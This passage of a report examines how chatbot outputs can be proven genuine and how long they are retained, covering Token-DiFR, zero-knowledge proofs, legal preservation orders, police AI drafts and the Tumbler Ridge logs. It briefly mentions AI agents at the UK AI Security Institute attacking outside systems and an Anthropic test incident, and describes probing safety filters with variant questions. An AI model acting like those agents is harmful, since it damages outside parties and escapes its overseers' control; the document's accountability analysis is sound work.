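*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) uses such a comparison to check AI companies' bills, matching one receipt to each request that the provider visibly accepted. The same approach could find missing log entries. If a shop's server sent an AI company 1,000 questions and the company's log has 999, one entry is missing. Someone who uses an AI company's own app usually has no independent count, so a saved copy of the conversation may be the only evidence that it took place.

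Invented entries are just as hard to detect if the company adds them at the time, because the chain preserves them like any other entry. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users sign each request with a private key, which the operator can't do for them, but ordinary chatbot users don't have such keys.

### Trusted timestamps

*Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) sets out the standard way to prove when a piece of data existed. The company sends a digest of the data to a time-stamp authority, which adds the time and signs the result without ever seeing the data itself. A company may run its own authority for internal purposes, but in a dispute it would again be vouching for itself.

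A timestamp proves that the data existed before a certain time. If the shop invented a conversation in December and dated it 4 November, it could not get a November timestamp from an honest authority. But a timestamp doesn't prove that the data were new, because the shop could have written the entry in October and had it stamped in November.

A chain helps with this because each entry includes the digest before it. If the authority stamped one digest at 9:00 and a later one at 10:00, the shop must have added the entries between them in that hour. As with two snapshots of a web page, the timestamps give a range rather than an exact time. That range is for when the shop logged a conversation, which could be later than when the conversation happened.

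### How Token-DiFR tests whether the model wrote the text

A company could write a false answer by hand and immediately hash it. To detect this, someone has to compare the text with what the model would have written. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published a method for this called Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), which allows for the small arithmetic differences that make exact repetition unreliable.

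The verifier needs the same model, the exact input, the logged text and the seed. The verifier runs the input and the logged text together through the model, which gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, at each position. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so the verifier can recreate it.

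Let *t* be the token in the log and *v* the token with the verifier's highest total. The score for that position is

δ = (ℓ[*v*] + *T* × *g*[*v*]) − (ℓ[*t*] + *T* × *g*[*t*])

where ℓ is the logit, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if this token is in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
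| First | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 2.6 |

The verifier would choose the second token, so that token scores 0 if it appears in the log. The first token scores only 0.2, and a slight difference in arithmetic might explain why the original server chose it. It would take a much larger difference to explain the third.

Without the noise, the first token would have had the highest total. A verifier who didn't know the seed could only say that the first two tokens were both plausible. Tests that ignore the seed are also easier to cheat. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model so that its tokens were as probable on average as the original's, a test based on probability did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model.

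### How well the test works

Karvonen and colleagues tried Token-DiFR on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts at temperature 1 with a known seed, then checked the answers against a reference setup. They report that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rate fell to 97% when a different type of GPU had generated the text and to 95% with different serving software.

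These match rates are less impressive than they look because the next token in ordinary text is often nearly certain. Even answers the same models generated with the wrong seed matched 76% to 85% of the time.

The verifier therefore averages the scores over many tokens. The table shows how well this separated faulty setups from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from the faulty setup scores higher than a batch from an honest one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

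| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.9993 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The honest text came from several hardware setups, which made small faults harder to see. When the verifier's setup matched the one that generated the text, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature.

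A chatbot's answer may be much shorter than that. "Yes, you can get a refund within 30 days" has about ten tokens, too few for a reliable result. These experiments also changed how the model ran, whereas a company trying to hide a mistake might change one word of the answer afterwards. In a long answer, that would barely affect the average.

An investigator who already knows which word is in dispute can look at its score separately. In the honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier's settings completely ruled out about five tokens in 10,000, and fewer than one in 10,000 of the rest scored above 2. A score of 2.6 on the disputed word would therefore be strong evidence against the log, though weaker evidence if the model had given two or more words nearly equal probabilities at that point.

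A score of 0 doesn't clear the company if it could choose the seed afterwards. If 5% of seeds made the model produce the wording the company wanted, the company would need to try about 20 seeds on average to find one. So the seed should depend on a random number from the user's device, or the company should have to commit to the seed before it sees the question.

The verifier also needs the whole input. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five commercial services running Llama 3.1 8B, three had noticeably high scores. Two of the three used an older template and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. If a log omits the system prompt, an investigator could easily mistake a genuine answer for a forged one.

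For a closed model, whose weights outsiders don't have, the company would have to run the test or give an investigator access.

### Activation fingerprints

While a model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. The operator can reduce these to a short fingerprint and save it with the log. A verifier later runs the same text through the model and compares the fingerprints, without needing the seed. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the method detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from just two tokens. Fingerprints often took less than one byte per token, though detecting a subtler fault across different GPUs took about seven.

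However, fingerprints prove only that the model processed the text of a disputed answer, not that it wrote it. The company could write any text it liked, run the real model over it and save genuine fingerprints. Fingerprints are much better at catching a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, since making the right fingerprints would require running the expensive model anyway.

### Exact re-execution

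If a service is deterministic, a verifier can run the request again and compare the results. Alves and colleagues built such a service at Eigen Labs, using batch-invariant calculations and fixed versions of the software. The operator publishes an encrypted record of each exchange with a signed receipt containing digests of the request and the output. For a limited time, anyone can challenge a result, and a group of verifiers then repeats the calculation. If they get a different answer, the operator loses money it has deposited.

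In 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs, every output matched exactly, and the service was only about 1.8% slower than usual. But none of the outputs matched exactly when the company compared H100s with the older A100s. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the company turned on error correction. A mismatch can therefore come from broken or unsuitable hardware as well as from a forged log.

The verifier can check part of an answer without regenerating all of it. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, took 32.13 seconds to generate a 792-token answer and 2.59 seconds to check its last 50 tokens. They suggest having several verifiers check random segments. This is a good way to catch a company that replaces whole answers, but someone who checks two of 20 segments has only a 10% chance of finding a single altered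 one. If the dispute is over one sentence, the verifier can check just that sentence.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a model's output without having the weights or running the model again. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a digest. It then produces a file containing a proof, which anyone can check, that those weights give this output for this input. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

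These proofs take a lot of computation, but less than they used to. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, cost about 6.4 cents, and takes up 134.8 MiB.

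Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. *Maverick* (2026) reports that, for a Llama model with about 400 billion parameters, proving one token after a 1,024-token prompt took 58.8 seconds on an H100, and verifying the proof took about 21 seconds.

A proof's coverage can matter as much as the resources needed to produce it. By default, FlashProve checks only the most probable next token. Solberg points out that it doesn't check random sampling and would accept a reply that someone had cut short. In the sale coat example, an answer without its second sentence would still pass. Sable's proofs cover every token, the sampling and the rule for when the answer ends, but they stop at the model's output, so they would not cover the shop's filter.

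Both systems also prove the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the modified and ordinary versions agreed on the most probable token at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, the two versions' answers would more likely than not differ within the first five tokens. A company that answered customers with the ordinary version could not later use Sable to prove those answers.

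Song's system, FlashProve-Next, avoids this by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation. But at its default settings, it can accept an answer in which almost half the tokens break the sampling rule. Guo and colleagues also use random audits, which add only about 1% to the cost of the service. They calculate that if a company cheats on 10% of requests, and each audit of a cheated request has a 1% chance of detecting it, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the company. Both approaches could expose routine cheating but would not help much to prove whether Air Canada's chatbot gave one particular answer to Moffatt.

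### What must survive until the dispute

All these methods depend on someone having kept the right material, and most of it is impossible to recreate later:

| Method | What a successful check proves | Main cost | What someone must have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | The entry has not changed since an outsider received the digest | Very little computing or storage | The exact entry, the digests needed to check it and the outsider's copy |
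| Trusted timestamp | The data existed by a certain time | One request for each digest stamped | The data, the signed timestamp and the means to check the signature |
| Token-DiFR | The text fits the model, input and seed | One pass through the model for each check | The weights, full input, text, settings, seed and sampling method |
| Activation fingerprints | The model processed the text | A few bytes per token, plus one pass for each check | The weights, full input, text, fingerprints and compression method |
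| Exact re-execution | The same setup gives exactly this text | A slightly slower service, plus a rerun | Everything Token-DiFR needs, plus the original software and a working GPU of the same type |
| Zero-knowledge proof made at the time | The committed model gives this output | Many times the cost of running the model | The proof, the commitment, the public input and output, and the software that checks the proof |

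The company under investigation normally supplies the old weights, which creates the same conflict of interest again. It could hand over a different version that supports its case. To rule this out, an outsider needs a digest of the weights that was made while the model was in use. Guo and colleagues' design includes such a commitment. Without one, a good Token-DiFR score shows only that the text fits the weights the company supplied, which may not be the ones used to answer the customer.

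Signatures also become less reliable over time. If someone steals the company's signing key in 2030, they can sign a false receipt and date it 2026. A timestamp from 2026 on the genuine receipt shows that the company signed it before the theft. The timestamp itself depends on a signature, so a log that has to last for decades needs a new timestamp before the old one becomes unreliable.

Of the four tests of authorship, only a zero-knowledge proof made at the time of the answer still works after the company has deleted the weights. But for a service that gave a million answers a day, proofs as large as Sable's would take up about 141 terabytes a day, while the text would take up only a few gigabytes. A company could instead prove only disputed answers, for a few cents each at Solberg's price. But since it could not know in advance which answers people would dispute, it would have to keep the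 weights, along with the full input and seed for every answer.

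## How long outputs are kept: company policy, court orders, law and privacy

A log is useful only if it still exists when somebody asks for it. Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022, and a tribunal decided his claim against the airline in 2024. If a business today relied on OpenAI or Anthropic to keep such a conversation, the supplier would usually delete it after about 30 days under its standard terms.

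### What the companies keep

Consumers have more control than businesses' customers do, because a saved chat normally stays in their account until they delete it. The table lists the retention periods from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed period; the user can delete them at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
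| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Copies that human reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours |
| Chats used to improve the models | De-identified copies can outlast deletion | De-identified copies for up to 5 years | Reviewed chats for up to 3 years |
| Content flagged as a breach of the rules | Longer than 30 days if security requires it | Up to 2 years, and safety scores for up to 7 | Longer if security or abuse prevention requires it |

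The long retention periods in the table are mostly of little help to someone in a dispute. To de-identify a chat, the company removes names and other identifying details and disconnects the chat from the account, so a user who deleted it probably couldn't recover it from the de-identified copy. OpenAI says that neither the user nor its support staff can restore a deleted chat.

Many disputes also involve conversations that would not be flagged. Anthropic keeps a conversation for two years if its automated systems flag it as violating the company's usage policy. An answer that misstates an airline's refund rules doesn't violate that policy, so the systems would not flag it for longer storage.

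Businesses that build products on these models send requests through an API, an interface for other companies' software. How long their outputs are kept depends on their contract and on which features they use.

| | OpenAI API | Claude API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Up to 30 days, in logs kept to detect abuse | Deleted within 30 days |
| Features that store conversations | For some features, until the customer deletes them | For some features, until the customer deletes them |
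| Flagged content | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years, and safety scores for up to 7 |
| Zero data retention | For approved customers, with exceptions | By agreement, with exceptions; normally unavailable for the most capable models |

OpenAI also says that one of its main interfaces stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer switches this off. Anthropic's pages differ on what happens to an ordinary request. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the 30-day limit in the table, while *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Both can be true if 30 days is only an upper limit, but a customer can't assume that Anthropic has last week's conversation.

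The same company may keep much more for a customer who wants records. When an organisation uses its compliance service, Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines, for six years by default. Another customer could use the same model with no storage at all.

In the sale coat example, the customer asked the shop's chatbot on 4 November about a refund. If the dispute reached a lawyer in mid-December, the AI company would probably have already deleted its copy of the chat. Both the shop and the customer would then have to rely on the shop's log.

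### Zero retention and safety monitoring

Under a zero data retention contract, the AI company doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's responses after the model has answered. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they are responsible for other people's confidential information. The AI company therefore also has no record of the conversations to give an investigator or a court later. The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI did not affect these customers because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve.

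In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention, with some exceptions, for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions of both, which were designated in November. Anthropic keeps these models' inputs and outputs for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, and a system that examines each request alone and keeps no record of it could miss the pattern.

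OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts the same argument about patterns but proposes to look for them without OpenAI staff being able to read the conversations. Automated systems check content that stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives a short signal giving the type of activity involved. However, OpenAI reserves the right in its API documentation to keep and review flagged content from particular customers when they use particular models, after written notice. Anthropic is also introducing an option for customers to hold the monitoring data themselves, so the two companies' positions are closer than they looked in the summer.

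Both arrangements were designed to catch misuse by customers, and they would be less useful to someone harmed by a customer's chatbot. If the shop holds the only readable copy, the AI company can't contradict the shop. The shop could also delete that copy, unless its contract or the law forbade it.

### What six months of text would cost to store

Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day and stores 8 kilobytes for each, enough for about 2,000 tokens of English. It would add 8,000 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 million gigabytes in six months. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the latest six months would cost about $29,000 a month, a trivial sum for a company with that many users.

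The estimate depends heavily on the length of the input. Eight kilobytes is just enough for the refund exchange, with its system prompt and one web page. An agent that works through a long task may receive 100,000 tokens at every step, or about 400 kilobytes. If every exchange were that long, six months of logs would take up 73 petabytes and cost nearly $1.5 million a month to store. The company could reduce both figures considerably by compressing the text and storing repeated material once, but images and video would increase them.

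Storage is only part of the expense of keeping outputs. OpenAI (2025) told the court in its copyright case that fully complying with the preservation order would take months of engineering work, because its systems were built to delete data on a schedule. A company also has to secure the records, search them and delete the right ones when a user asks. These costs are harder to estimate, but they and the privacy objections are better reasons for short retention than the price of storage.

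### The order to keep everything ChatGPT wrote

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles. Other news organisations brought similar claims. Anyone trying to prove that ChatGPT had given readers copies of articles would want to see its past outputs, but OpenAI was deleting some of them every day at users' request.

In January 2025 the news organisations asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve everything. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation of the output log data", but she asked OpenAI whether it could set aside the conversations that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. Wang's *Order* (2025) recounts OpenAI's reply that users had made choices about their data and that many privacy laws gave them the right to do so.

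The news organisations asked again on 12 May, and Wang granted the request the next day. OpenAI had to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would set the data aside without an order, and that the number of deleted conversations appeared significant. The order applied only from then on, so it could not recover anything OpenAI had already deleted.

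OpenAI objected on 3 June. It argued that both sides would have to work from a sample anyway, because nobody could read even the tens of billions of conversations that users had not deleted. The news organisations had suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI called this speculation and said the news organisations had produced no evidence that ordinary users got around paywalls this way or deleted the evidence. It added that the theory made no sense for API customers, who couldn't choose particular conversations to delete.

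The theory was unproven but plausible, because a sample of what people choose to keep can easily be biased. Suppose users delete 10% of conversations, and copied articles appear in 40 of every million kept conversations but 200 of every million deleted ones. The true rate would be 56 per million, so a sample of kept conversations, with a rate of 40 per million, would understate it by nearly 30%.

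Wang had seen this difficulty, and on 16 May she asked for proposals to test whether the deleted conversations differed from the rest. At a hearing on 27 May she endorsed a sampling method that OpenAI had suggested, but she left the preservation order in place in the meantime. On the figures above, a random sample of a million deleted conversations would have been enough to reveal the difference, since it would contain about 200 copied articles instead of 40. An order to keep such a sample would have served the news organisations nearly as well and allowed most deletions to go ahead. But OpenAI might have avoided the broad order by offering something similar in January, when Wang first asked.

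District Judge Sidney Stein, who supervises the case, rejected OpenAI's objection later in June. He pointed out that OpenAI had told users in its terms that it might keep data for legal reasons. One user had tried to join the case to protect the privacy of people outside it, but the court refused on procedural grounds. OpenAI was therefore the main representative of the hundreds of millions of people whose deleted chats were at stake, though its interests only partly matched theirs.

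The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreed order that Wang signed on 9 October, according to TechRound. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company returned to its usual deletion schedule. OpenAI still held some user data from April to September 2025 in restricted storage for legal purposes, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If someone in Ohio deleted a chat in July 2025, OpenAI may therefore have kept it long after the 30 days it promised.

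### The 20 million conversations

The parties argued separately about which of the preserved conversations the news organisations could read. OpenAI says they first asked for 1.4 billion. By July 2025 they were asking for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. The news organisations accepted the sample but reserved the right to ask for more, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

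OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and in early December she refused to reconsider. OpenAI appealed to Stein, who upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

OpenAI's strongest argument was that very little of the material could be relevant. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) says the news organisations themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations were potentially relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. To find them, the news organisations' lawyers and experts would gain access to millions of conversations about people's health, money and marriages.

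Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations without any of the plaintiffs' text could also bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for and whether it replaces the original articles. If OpenAI selected only conversations containing the plaintiffs' text, they could not show how ordinary users behave. OpenAI had also accused the Times of manipulating ChatGPT into reproducing Times articles, and according to The Decoder, Wang considered the logs relevant to that accusation.

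A search also finds only what its designer thought to look for. Anthropic's first search of its own test transcripts missed an incident because it covered the wrong set of transcripts, even though Anthropic had reason to want to find it, whereas OpenAI would have been searching for evidence against itself. The court could have had a neutral expert run the search instead, which would have exposed the conversations to fewer people. But the expert would still have needed the full sample, as would anyone measuring how common the copying was.

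Wang relied on three protections for users: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting what the parties could do with the material. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company complied under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. It also notes that Wang and the Times had both cited Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case.

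On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, in addition to the 20 million. These date from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she postponed a decision on whether to penalise OpenAI. Nobody could recreate the evidence in these older logs, because asking today's ChatGPT for an article would test the filter and show little about what the product did without it. In August 2026 the court dismissed some of the Times's claims, but the case continues.

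### What the law requires companies to keep

A preservation order applies to one company in one dispute. General laws on AI records mostly require companies to log events or report incidents, and few clearly require anyone to keep a model's outputs.

| Rule | Main duty | Must outputs be kept? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | Not in general | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
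| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep those logs for at least six months | Only if the logs contain them | As for Article 12 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisations using the systems keep the logs they control for at least six months | Only if the logs contain them | As for Article 12 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers report serious incidents | No | Tied to high-risk systems, so in practice probably the same dates |
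| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models report critical safety incidents | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar reporting duty | No | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 524 | Police keep the first AI draft of a report | Yes | 1 January 2026 |

The European dates follow the 2026 amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes such as hiring, credit decisions and policing, or as safety parts of products such as medical devices. An airline's customer-service chatbot would not normally be one, so a European customer in Moffatt's position could not rely on Articles 12, 19 or 26 to find the conversation.

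Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks, track the system's performance after sale and monitor its use. A hiring tool could arguably meet this with an entry such as "candidate 5512 scored at 14:03, model version 7, no error". That entry would show that the system scored the candidate at that time, but not the score or the explanation the recruiter read. Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

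The six months in Articles 19 and 26(6) are a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change the period, so a company that keeps personal data for longer has to be able to justify doing so.

According to Sidhu and colleagues' summary, Article 73 gives a provider 15 days to tell the authorities in most cases, 10 if someone has died and 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told them, the provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule does not protect a conversation that the company deleted before anyone noticed the harm.

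Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to Sidhu and colleagues. New York's law allows 72 hours. Neither law sets a period for keeping users' conversations. A developer might keep them anyway, because it can't describe an incident properly without records. But if a law only requires reports, a careless company can report fewer incidents by keeping no records, because it will discover fewer of them.

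### Police reports and their missing drafts

SB 524 is the clearest example of a law that requires an operator's customers to keep the output itself. It followed concern about products such as Draft One, which the police equipment company Axon introduced in 2024. Draft One uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft, fills in gaps and signs it.

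EFF found in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original draft. Once an officer copied the text into the department's report system and closed the window, only the edited version remained. An Axon manager had said publicly that this was deliberate, because stored drafts would give police and prosecutors more material to disclose.

Suppose the filed report includes the phrase "reached for his waistband", but the video doesn't show the suspect doing this. The officer might have added the phrase from memory, or the model might have generated it in error and the officer might have missed it while checking. The defence would want to know which, because only the officer's memory is evidence. With the first draft, anyone could compare the two texts in a minute. Without it, the court has only the officer's recollection of where the phrase came from, perhaps a year after the arrest. The body-camera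 recording would still exist, but running the model on it again might produce a different draft.

Since the start of 2026, California law has required police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The official report must state that an officer used AI and name the program, and the officer must sign it. The department must also keep a record of who used the program and which recordings it worked from.

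This is a sensible rule because it ties the draft to a record that the department already has to keep. Nobody has to guess which drafts will matter, and keeping the draft adds little privacy risk because it describes the same people and events as the report. The first draft would show that the model wrote the sentence about the waistband. To explain why, an investigator would also need the model version and the instructions that Axon's software sent with the transcript, which the law doesn't require anyone to keep.

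The same reasoning could apply outside policing. If a model drafted part of a patient's record, a hospital that keeps the record for ten years could keep the draft for just as long. An insurer could keep what its chatbot told a claimant for as long as it keeps the claim file. Neither would have to store every casual question people asked a chatbot.

### The Tumbler Ridge logs

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before committing suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the attacker had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California for negligence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes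 the dispute over whether the public should see the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT.

The logs had survived and the parties had them, so they argued over whether the logs should stay secret. OpenAI wanted all of them sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts when companies may disclose users' electronic communications.

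On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal. US courts normally keep their records open, and OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons to make an exception. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. No person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, though the request had been pending for more than a month. OpenAI had also not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Corley found a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations.

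She ordered the release for 8 December, with narrow redactions. Conversations that gave tactical advice or help with weapons and explosives will stay out of the release while the parties work out a limited proposal for sealing them. The plaintiffs had also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused, because a central issue in the case was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

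OpenAI was defending a user's privacy, but the logs could also embarrass the company. Outsiders can't easily separate these two motives, either in this case or in the one brought by the Times. Privacy arguments can still be right when a company benefits from them, but a court has good reason to ask, as Corley did, whether anybody whose privacy is at stake shares the objection. That question is less useful for the 20 million conversations in New York, because the users probably don't know that their conversations are in the sample.

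The dates also bear on how long a company should keep records. The attack came more than seven months after the ban. If OpenAI had kept the banned account's conversations for only 30 days, or even for the AI Act's minimum of six months, nobody could have examined after the attack what the company had known in June. Releasing logs publicly can expose names and private details of people who never used the product, though redaction can remove some of this information.

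### The case against keeping everything

Most chatbot conversations will never matter to anyone but the user. A service that handled a billion conversations a day and kept them for six months would store about 180 billion. If one in a million led to a dispute, only about 180,000 of them would be needed as evidence.

The most obvious danger of keeping conversations rather than deleting them is a breach, because a single successful attack on a central archive could expose millions of people. Leaked chat logs would be especially damaging because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't put in an email. OpenAI's court filing mentions household budgets, details of relationships and trade secrets.

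Removing names from logs may not hide who the users are. Neighbours could easily recognise a user who describes a rare illness, a job at the only pharmacy in a named village and a recent divorce. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to protect with pseudonyms or by combining records. They list the conflict between monitoring and privacy among the field's unsolved problems. Removing more detail would protect people better but could destroy evidence. In a complaint about medical advice, for example, whether the advice was wrong may depend on the patient's age and symptoms.

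Storing conversations also lets people with legal powers demand them. If a company keeps logs to investigate a model's mistakes, the police can use them to investigate its users, and a husband's lawyer can use them in a divorce. A promise to use the records only for safety binds the company but not a court. OpenAI argues that people speak more freely when they know they can delete a conversation. This is plausible, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so. Someone who avoids asking about an abusive partner or a drug problem for fear of a permanent record loses a chance to get help.

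People in many places have a legal right to have their personal data deleted. European data-protection law lets people ask for erasure and requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary. It makes exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so a company can keep a disputed conversation. The company would struggle to use the exception for legal claims to keep every conversation just because any of them might later be disputed.

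### Shorter periods, with exceptions

The usual compromise is to delete most records quickly and put a hold on the relevant ones after an incident. This works if someone notices the incident before its records are deleted. The UK AI Security Institute detected unusual traffic three days after its agents began attacking outside systems, well within any ordinary retention period. Anthropic didn't find its fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. If it had deleted test transcripts after 30 days, the transcripts of that incident would have been gone before it could place a hold.

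How long it takes to notice a harm depends on how the output is used. A programmer usually finds out within hours that a suggested command doesn't work. A traveller may discover that a refund rule was wrong when the airline rejects the claim two months later, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model was involved. A single retention period will therefore be too long for some uses and too short for others.

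It is therefore better to keep logs longer for risky uses than to keep all logs longer. The period could depend on the decision the output affected, as in SB 524, or on the time the law allows for bringing a claim. The business that deploys the model would have to keep the log, because the AI company may not know whether a request came from a game or a benefits office. The burden would also fall on organisations that already hold customer records and have rules for protecting them. The main weakness is that general-purpose chatbots have no declared use, and the same app may help someone write a birthday card and decide whether to go to hospital.

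Companies can also restrict who reads the records. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read stored conversations with Covered Models, only a few approved reviewers can see flagged ones, and every access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. OpenAI gave a small, audited team access to the data it preserved for the Times case. Such controls reduce the risk from curious or dishonest employees. They don't protect users from a court order, such as the one for 20 million conversations, and they don't make a stolen archive less harmful unless the thief lacks the encryption keys.

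Users could hold the long-term copies themselves. A chatbot could offer a download and a signed receipt at the end of each conversation, and the company could then delete the text and keep only its digest. If only the user received the random value hashed with the text, the company's records would reveal nothing about the conversation, but the user could still prove that the saved text was genuine. This would have fully protected Moffatt and cost the airline almost nothing.

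But it protects only people who took part in the conversation and saved a copy. Ashley MacIsaac did not make the search that produced the false summary, and a suspect doesn't receive the draft of a police report. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge would have had no reason to save a copy for the victims' families. When an output can harm someone who never sees it, the operator has to keep the record long enough for that person to have a realistic chance of finding out.
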